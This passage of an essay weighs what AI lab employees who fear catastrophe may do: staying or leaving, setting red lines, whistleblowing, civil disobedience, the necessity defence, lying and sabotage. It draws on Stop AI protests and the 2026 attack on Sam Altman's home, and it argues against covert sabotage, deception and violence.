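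*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that people's views tend to move towards the average of those around them, often too slowly for them to notice, and that employees with a lot of company stock may find it harder to think clearly about risk. It adds that a new employee's views might also become more accurate, if her colleagues know something she doesn't.

No published experiment seems to have measured how working for an AI lab changes people's estimates of danger, but there is good evidence from other kinds of work. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous certain offenders were. All of them read the same files, but those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than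 those who believed they were working for the defence. The gap was larger on the test that left more room for personal judgement, and estimating the chance that an AI system escapes control leaves even more room.

A bargaining experiment suggests a partial remedy. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and her colleagues had pairs of students play the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. When the students knew their side before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. The bias seems to arise partly while people read the evidence, so a judgement formed before someone has a side to defend should be more reliable.

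These experiments lasted hours rather than years, and none of the participants thought their own lives were at risk. Anthropic also looks like a counterexample to the simplest version of Elmore's claim, since Samuel Marks says concern there tends to rise with seniority. The company's staff may have kept their fears but changed their minds about what to do. Coxon described to Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race and were concentrating on making their own work safe.

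Bengio, who was a university professor rather than a lab employee, says that he fooled himself too. For years he believed that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time, because he wanted to go on doing work he loved. A researcher who leaves a lab for a non-profit, a campaign or a rival company loses the lab's salary and shares, but she will have new reasons to believe in whatever she does next.

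### Adding it up

A researcher can compare the two choices by estimating

*value of staying* = *S* + *I* + *W* − *C* − *L*.

*S* is the safety work she would do at the lab beyond what her replacement would do. *I* is her influence on colleagues and managers, and *W* is the value of being able to warn people later. *C* is the capabilities progress she would add beyond what her replacement would. *L* is the value of leaving now, including the effect of a public departure and the work she would do afterwards. If the total is negative, she should leave.

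Suppose an alignment researcher is deciding whether to stay at an AI lab for the next year or leave. All the figures below are invented, and one point represents cutting the chance of catastrophe by one in a million.

| Term | Her assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, extra safety work | Her work is worth 10 and a replacement's 4 | +6 |
| *I*, influence | She occasionally improves a decision | +2 |
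| *W*, warning later | 10% chance that she sees an emergency × 50% that she speaks up × 20% that people act × 400 points if they do | +4 |
| *C*, extra capabilities progress | Some of her methods also help the lab to scale | −5 |
| *L*, leaving now | Some publicity, and useful work outside | −4 |
| **Total** | | **+3** |

She should stay, but only just. Suppose that years of good pay and polite meetings have made her less brave than she thinks, so the chance that she would speak up in an emergency is 10% instead of 50%. *W* falls from 4 points to 0.8 and the total drops to −0.2, so she should leave. The break-even chance is 12.5%. Even at 50%, she should leave if her replacement's work would be worth more than 7 points instead of 4.

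Her real estimates would be far too rough for a three-point difference to settle anything. The calculation is more useful for showing her which beliefs to check. Recruiters can tell her something about her likely replacement. How she responded to the last serious problem she saw is some evidence of whether she would speak up in an emergency.

Staying also keeps her options open, since she can leave later but a lab is unlikely to take back someone who has called it reckless. This is a reason to stay when the two choices seem about equally good, but it will sound just as convincing every year, and Hirschman's officials could have used it to justify staying throughout the war.

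### Who should stay, and where

For a capabilities researcher, *S* is close to zero and *C* is large. She can justify staying only if she has a lot of influence or might reveal a lot later. Brundage thought that people in capabilities and product jobs could do good by using their influence to push for safety. That is plausible for a research director who can refuse to start a training run, but much less so for a recent hire.

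Security engineers have perhaps the best case for staying. Anyone who steals a dangerous model will probably be less careful with it than the lab was, so protecting it is useful even if the lab should never have trained it. Evaluators have a weaker case, because they can do similar work at METR or a government institute, where they may be freer to publish. If labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, an evaluator will lose much less by leaving, but for now labs can decide what outsiders see and redact what they report.

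The number of safety staff at a lab also matters. In a discussion below his essay, Shlegeris said that he usually advised people against leaving companies with very few safety staff. He made an exception for Anthropic because he thought so many people there would try to introduce reasonable safeguards that one more added little, though it might still be a good place to do research that other companies could use. If he is right, losing Benton would matter less at Anthropic than losing one of ten safety staff would at a careless company.

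A safety researcher is most useful at a lab that is careless enough to need her but tolerant enough to let her work. This argument for staying implies that she should prefer the most reckless lab she can find, but such a lab may ignore her or keep her away from the models, and then she achieves nothing by staying. Once her lab starts refusing even easy safeguards, the argument no longer applies.

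### Deciding before the pressure comes

If a job can change a person's judgement, she has reason to make some decisions before she starts it. A reply to Elmore's post suggested that anyone joining a lab should publicly name the yellow lines that, if crossed, would make her seriously reconsider, and the red lines that would commit her to changing course. The bargaining experiment gives this some support, because she would set the lines before she had a side. Someone who left METR for OpenAI took a similar precaution by publishing his opinions the day before he started, because they might be difficult to express later and he might change his mind.

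A red line has to describe something the researcher could see happen. "I'll leave if the lab releases a model after its outside testers say they can't tell whether it is safe" is much better than "I'll leave if it gets too dangerous", which is useless because her sense of what is too dangerous may shift. An OpenAI employee who had written the first promise in the spring would have had to leave in September, when the company released Astra, or explain to whoever held a copy of the promise why she had decided the release was reasonable. The person holding the copy should work somewhere else. Labs have rewritten their own safety commitments when these became inconvenient, and an individual can do so even more easily if nobody is checking.

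One safety researcher at OpenAI has proposed a pledge for people in jobs like his. They would refuse capabilities work, check whether each project did more good than harm even if managers called it safety research, and stay in touch with outsiders whose judgement they respected. He says he has followed roughly these rules for five years, so they can be kept. Critics replied that the pledge might encourage people to convince themselves that whatever they were doing was good. Staying in touch with outsiders is the best protection against that.

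Lines can also be badly placed. A lab may become dangerous in a way nobody foresaw, without crossing any of them. Or it may cross one just when a researcher could do most by staying, because she is the only person who understands what has gone wrong. She could allow for this by promising a particular action instead of resignation, such as going to the board within a week and to a regulator within a month if the board does nothing.

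Savings make such promises easier to keep. A researcher who takes home $400,000 a year and spends $100,000 saves three years' living costs for every year she works, so she can afford to quit. Company shares are a poor substitute, because she may not be able to sell them and their value depends on the lab's success. With plenty of money, she still may not feel free to leave. A financial adviser quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) said that even very successful engineers with a lot of equity kept asking what would happen if their luck changed. Giving money away doesn't fully solve this, because her donations become a new reason to keep earning.

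A threat to resign works best before the lab has decided, because changing course is easier then. Daniela Amodei's offer to step down over Greg Brockman's role worked at OpenAI because the managers needed her and could easily give her what she wanted. A junior researcher who threatens to leave over a training run worth billions has neither advantage, and her manager may just accept her resignation or stop telling her things. She should make the threat only if she is willing to carry it out, since nobody will believe her next one if she stays. Her threat will be more convincing if others on her team are prepared to leave with her.

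## Does the risk of extinction justify any tactic?

Suppose a researcher thinks the model her lab is about to train may well kill everyone. She has argued with her managers, gone to the board and threatened to resign, but the lab is going ahead anyway. It may seem absurd to her to let an employment contract keep her from doing more.

### The case for doing whatever it takes

Most people accept that moral rules have exceptions, and that greater dangers justify greater exceptions. A passer-by may break down a neighbour's door to get a child out of a fire. An employee who finds that her company is about to poison a city's reservoir may copy its files and lie to her boss about it. Many philosophers hold a view called threshold deontology, on which the rules against lying and promise-breaking apply only until obeying them would have sufficiently bad consequences. Human extinction would meet that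 threshold if anything would.

The lab also has a weak claim on her loyalty. It has no right to risk everybody's lives without their consent, so it can't reasonably demand that she help hide the risk. Normally she could leave the problem to the authorities, but no American regulator has clear power to stop a training run. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, saying that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". If that is literally true, ordinary workplace rules hardly seem to apply.

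With 8.2 billion people alive, a tactic that cut the chance of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points would save 8.2 million lives on average. On this calculation, the risk of extinction appears to justify any tactic, and the harm of breaking a contract is tiny by comparison.

The argument is right about the contract. If breaking it really would make extinction less likely, she may break it. But the size of the danger can't show that a tactic would reduce it. Suppose a tactic has a chance *q* of working, in which case it lowers the chance of extinction by *a*. Otherwise it backfires and raises the chance by *b*. With *N* lives at stake, the expected number of lives saved is

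*N* × [*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*].

A larger *N* makes the result bigger, but only the part in brackets determines whether it is a gain or a loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tactic has a 10% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point and a 90% chance of adding 0.2 points because the lab becomes more secretive. On average, the tactic then raises the risk by 0.08 points, which adds about 6.6 million expected deaths. Someone who believes that everyone could die therefore has more reason than others to worry about backfiring.

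People with other fears can use the same argument. An employee who is sure that a Chinese victory in the AI race would mean permanent tyranny could use it to justify faking a safety test so that her lab can move faster.

### When she may tell outsiders, and when she must

Breaking a confidence is the mildest of the drastic tactics, and philosophers have studied it the most. The business ethicist Richard De George developed the standard conditions in the 1980s while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought an employee may go public if:

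1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. she has reported the threat to her immediate superior; and
3. her superior has done nothing effective, and she has then tried every other channel inside the company, including the board if necessary.

He thought she must go public if two further conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right; and
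5. she has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

A researcher whose evidence is a forecast can meet the second and third conditions by going through internal channels. The first is harder to meet, because she can say only that the model might do harm. But De George surely didn't mean to exclude a 10% chance of killing everyone, since people treat far smaller risks of far smaller disasters as serious. She fails the fourth condition, because impartial observers disagree about what the evidence shows. It's also doubtful that she meets the fifth, since no protest resignation is known to have stopped a training run. So De George would probably permit her to speak out but not require her to.

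That answer is perhaps too comfortable for researchers. His conditions excuse people from speaking when a danger is hard to document, as an unprecedented danger always will be.

The philosopher Michael Davis made a different objection to the standard theory in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He pointed out that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they reveal. Roger Boisjoly testified about Challenger's seals after the shuttle had broken up, so a theory about preventing harm cannot easily explain why he ought to have testified. Davis's explanation was that Boisjoly would have been complicit if he had kept quiet, because his work would have helped Morton Thiokol to mislead the investigators.

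On Davis's theory, a person must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and she believes that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She doesn't have to show that speaking will work.

This theory is much more demanding than De George's for a capabilities researcher, because her work plainly contributes to the model. It is less demanding for a cleaner who finds an alarming memo in a bin. Resigning quietly might not be enough to meet the researcher's duty, since the lab keeps the code she wrote. But whether she has the duty depends on whether training the model is a serious wrong, and a researcher who puts the risk at 5% can't settle that while careful colleagues put it at 0.1%. Because Davis requires her belief to be true,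 she may not know whether she has the duty until it is too late to act on it.

Both theories fit her case better if she reveals facts instead of her forecast. She knows which tests the lab skipped, what the agents did in training and what the lab plans for the coming year. She may also know what her superiors say in private. If executives told one another that the risk was 10% and told a regulator that it was negligible, an impartial observer could recognise the wrong without an opinion about superintelligence. The law may not protect her, but her moral case would be strong.

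### Law-breaking, in public and in secret

A researcher might also consider breaking the law. John Rawls gave the best-known account of civil disobedience, defining it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. In his view, protesters accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general, and they should normally try legal means first. Crooked Timber's *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018) explains that Rawls was writing about a nearly just society in which some serious injustices remain.

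Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, came close to his model. On 22 February 2025, she and other members of the group Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they stayed, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Before her trial, she said she was willing to accept the consequences.

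Rawls's protester appeals to the majority's sense of justice, which fits a dispute over segregation better than one over AI. Nearly everyone agrees that killing all of humanity would be wrong, but they disagree about whether a particular model might do it. A sit-in can show that a protester is sincere, but not that her forecast is right. An employee who published internal evidence under her own name and stayed to face the lawsuit would follow Rawls's model more usefully, because the public could judge the evidence. Most breaches of confidence aren't crimes, so strictly speaking she might not be disobeying the law.

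The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks Rawls's model leaves out too much justified resistance. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as justice, fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also require people to break it. She thinks lawbreaking can sometimes be justified even when it is covert, evasive, offensive or violent. Her opening examples in *Uncivil Disobedience* include the British suffragettes, who smashed shop windows and cut telegraph wires to demand the vote. But she holds that resisters must still respect other people's basic interests and look for the least harmful course that would work.

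The two approaches differ on covert leaks. Edward Snowden secretly copied documents about American surveillance, then identified himself and tried to justify what he had done. Some scholars count this as civil disobedience because he took responsibility afterwards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. Delmas classes covert acts as uncivil, but she doesn't treat that as proof that they are wrong.

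Her argument is hard to apply to a frontier lab. The suffragettes broke windows partly because they couldn't vote, while an American AI researcher can vote, hire a lawyer and get a journalist's attention. A dangerous model would also threaten billions of people abroad who can't vote in American elections, which is a good reason for the researcher to take risks on their behalf. But none of them has asked her to, and many would disagree with her about AI.

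### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn's lawyer argued necessity, a legal defence that excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent a greater harm. In California the defendant has to prove that:

- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- she did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
- she believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have agreed; and
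- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

The necessity defence suits a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard, but protesters struggle to meet nearly every part of it. Courts usually require an imminent danger, and they can almost always point to a legal alternative such as lobbying. A sit-in must also be capable of preventing the harm, and blocking one door for a few hours doesn't stop a training run. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), which involved people who had disrupted a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador, a federal appeals court ruled out the defence for protesters who break one law to oppose a different policy, partly because they can always petition Congress. A lab employee would have a further problem, since a prosecutor could argue that she had helped to create the emergency.

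The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn, but a judge had quashed her subpoena for Sam Altman. The jury convicted her on all four charges. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes Krueger as saying that the jury rejected the necessity defence. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one charge on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days, seven of which she had to serve. She went to jail on 14 August 2026.

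Protesters occasionally succeed with a necessity defense. In 2018 a Boston judge accepted it from 13 people who had obstructed work on a gas pipeline, but prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions, so little was at stake.

It is also unclear whether disruption wins people over. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking roads, reduced support for the movements behind them. Markus Ostarek and colleagues reported in 2024 that after activists blocked London's orbital motorway, people who became more aware of the activists' group also became more supportive of a moderate environmental group. Both could be true, since disruption could make a group less popular while helping moderates. A lab employee who joined a blockade might therefore help her colleagues' cause while damaging her own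 standing with them.

### Lying to colleagues

Besides the politician who orders torture, Michael Walzer gave a milder example of dirty hands, in which a good candidate can win an election only by making a corrupt deal with a local party boss. Walzer hoped the candidate would make the deal and feel guilty about it, because a politician who felt no guilt would make such deals too easily. He also admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill a tyrannical official and accept execution as their punishment.

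A researcher who deceived her colleagues to prevent a catastrophe could claim to have dirty hands in this sense, but to meet Walzer's standard she would still have to confess eventually and accept the penalty. She also lacks a politician's authority, since nobody elected her and voters can't remove her if she has judged badly.

Some lies are easier to excuse than others. If an employee has made a confidential report to the attorney general and her manager asks about it, she can refuse to answer, and few people would condemn her for falsely saying no. Faking a test result to make a model look dangerous is far worse, because safety research depends on people believing the results.

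Suppose managers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the safety team's test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A flag then raises the chance that the model is dangerous to 64%. Suppose managers then learn that worried testers fake a flag on one in five of the models that pass. A flag now raises the chance to only 28%, because most flagged models are safe. Faking a flag might delay one model, but it would make honest testers' later warnings less than half as convincing.

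### Sabotage

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or obstructing the lab's work, usually in secret. Employees who refuse to work or go on strike withdraw only their own labour, whereas a saboteur takes decisions about the lab's work away from everyone else. If she succeeds in secret, they don't know she has done so.

Many people admire the Norwegian agents who sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water, a material for nuclear research, during the Second World War. They had about the best justification a saboteur can have, since an enemy had occupied their country and they acted for its legitimate government and its allies. But in 1944 they sank a ferry carrying heavy water, killing 14 Norwegian civilians, and historians now know Germany was nowhere near a bomb. An AI researcher would act without such authority and against a less certain enemy, and she could be just as wrong about the danger.

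Philosophers who defend damage to property usually mean damage done much more openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of pacifists who hammer on the nose cones of warheads, which does minor damage and has an obvious message. Secret damage to an AI project sends no message. It could also leave the lab with a model that its staff understand less well, the opposite of what a safety researcher wants. It is hard to see how an employee could be confident enough of the result to justify the damage.

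### One mistaken person in a hundred

Even conscientious people will sometimes misjudge a drastic act, and the more people who are able to carry it out, the likelier it is that someone will. Suppose 100 lab employees could each do something that would in fact make matters worse, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994,

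or about 99%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the group has to be selfish or biased. Whoever makes the largest error in favour of acting decides for everyone.

In their model, each person estimates an act's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, each person has about a 16% chance of acting by mistake. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about one half.

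"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that each person become more reluctant to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. Someone deciding whether to act can discuss it with the others. If secrecy makes that impossible, she can imagine that she is the only one who would act. Everyone else in her position would then have decided against it, which is evidence that she has made a mistake. In one version of the model, where acts are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only if her estimate of the act's value is at least one standard deviation above zero.

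One of their examples is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist famous for leaving the bomb project on his own. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out he decided on his own to tell colleagues, which helped to start the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The 99% figure assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Colleagues at a lab read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the chance that somebody acted wrongly would be 5%, but if they were wrong, all 100 might act.

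The unilateralist's curse also applies to labs. If five labs each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one trains it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This may be the best reason to distrust decisions by individual companies. But it doesn't show that an employee should respond by acting unilaterally herself, because she could also misjudge the risk.

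Groups also go wrong by staying silent. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students sitting alone in separate rooms heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann's "volunteer's dilemma" gives one explanation. Everyone in a group of *n* people wants somebody to act, and one volunteer is enough, but volunteering costs *c* and each person loses *b* if nobody does it. If they all reason in the same way and can't coordinate, the chance that nobody acts is

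(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

When volunteering is half as bad for a person as the loss it prevents, nobody acts 25% of the time in a group of two and almost 50% of the time in a group of 100, so a warning becomes less likely as the number of witnesses grows.

A researcher therefore has to ask whether she is alone because the others disagree or because they are waiting. She can often find out by talking to a few of them. If she can't, she should consider which mistake would be easier to correct. An unnecessary report to a regulator wastes some time and may hurt her career, but staying silent is usually more dangerous. The reverse is true of an act that nobody can undo. Bostrom and colleagues mention The Progressive, an American magazine whose staff worked out how the hydrogen bomb functioned and published the mechanism because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm. Even if they were wrong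 about that, they could not make the mechanism secret again.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

On 10 April 2026, shortly before 4 a.m., someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire at the gate and hurt nobody. Altman lives there with his husband and their toddler, whose photograph he posted hours later, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Less than two hours after the attack, police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he was trying to break in and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

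He was carrying a document that presented AI as a threat to human survival and advocated violence, according to the criminal complaint described in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. State prosecutors charged him with crimes including two counts of attempted murder, and he also faces federal charges. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman House Attack Case* (2026) reports that his public defender said he had been having a mental health crisis and called the charges too harsh. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

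Activist groups condemned the attack immediately. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over two years but had no role in the group. Stop AI said he had once asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he was told it would. Many people outside these circles were less troubled. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes social media users joking about the attack and offering to pay the suspect's bail.

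Violence of this kind is wrong even if AI is as dangerous as the attacker is said to have believed. A forecast that most of the world disputes can't make a person a legitimate target, let alone his family or a security guard. The "gun to our heads" comparison fails here because defensive force is justified only when it is necessary to stop an imminent attack, and hurting an executive wouldn't stop the development of AI. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, his staff were ready to go on building the same models at Microsoft.

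The attack also hurt people who oppose scaling openly. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. Reporters asked her about the firebombing when she landed, she told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Elmore had earlier expelled Stop AI's two founders because they wanted to break the law. In November 2025 one of them, Sam Kirchner, allegedly assaulted a fellow leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence, and then disappeared. OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, and some of its members worried that people would associate them with the April attack.

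The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt blames people who keep insisting that extinction is imminent, because she thinks such talk can radicalise anxious young followers even without calling for violence. Transformer answers that decades of frightening climate warnings have not produced a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives. Her criticism is fairer when applied to careless language. John Sherman lost his job at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the labs. He said he regretted the words. We can't expect people who believe in the danger to hide their belief, but they can say plainly that violence is wrong and give frightened listeners something lawful to do.

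Inside a lab, sabotage or deception would do similar damage. OpenAI asked employees to unlock their personal phones after a single press report about a model's design. A lab that discovered a saboteur would investigate its staff much more aggressively, starting with the people who had spoken most openly about extinction. Alignment researchers could lose access to the models they are supposed to check, and managers would have an excuse to turn away outside evaluators. The lab might continue scaling with fewer people able to see what it was doing.

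### Tests for a tactic

A researcher who is considering something drastic can ask herself six questions:

1. Evidence: would an impartial person who had seen what she has seen agree that the danger is serious?
2. Proportion: is the harm she would do small compared with the harm she could realistically prevent, and who would suffer it?
3. Last resort: has she tried the milder options, or is there too little time for them?
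4. Likely success: can she explain how the act would reduce the danger, including what the lab and its rivals would do the week after?
5. Openness: would she put her name to it, at least afterwards, and accept the consequences?
6. Reversibility: if she turns out to be wrong, can anyone undo it?

Suppose her lab has skipped a test that its own safety framework requires, and her managers and the board have ignored her. Sending the records to the attorney general would pass easily. She may ask the official to keep her name confidential, because openness matters less when someone else can check what she has done. If she instead published the lab's entire internal archive, she would expose colleagues' private messages and perhaps dangerous technical details, and nobody could take them back. Sabotage would fail on openness and probably on its chance of success. Violence against people is ruled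 out from the start, however well it scores on the other questions.

Her own answers will tend to favour whatever she already wants to do, so before acting she should put the questions to someone she trusts who doesn't share her forecast, leaving out any secrets that person has no right to know. If she wants to hide even the general outline of the plan from that person, she should not carry it out.
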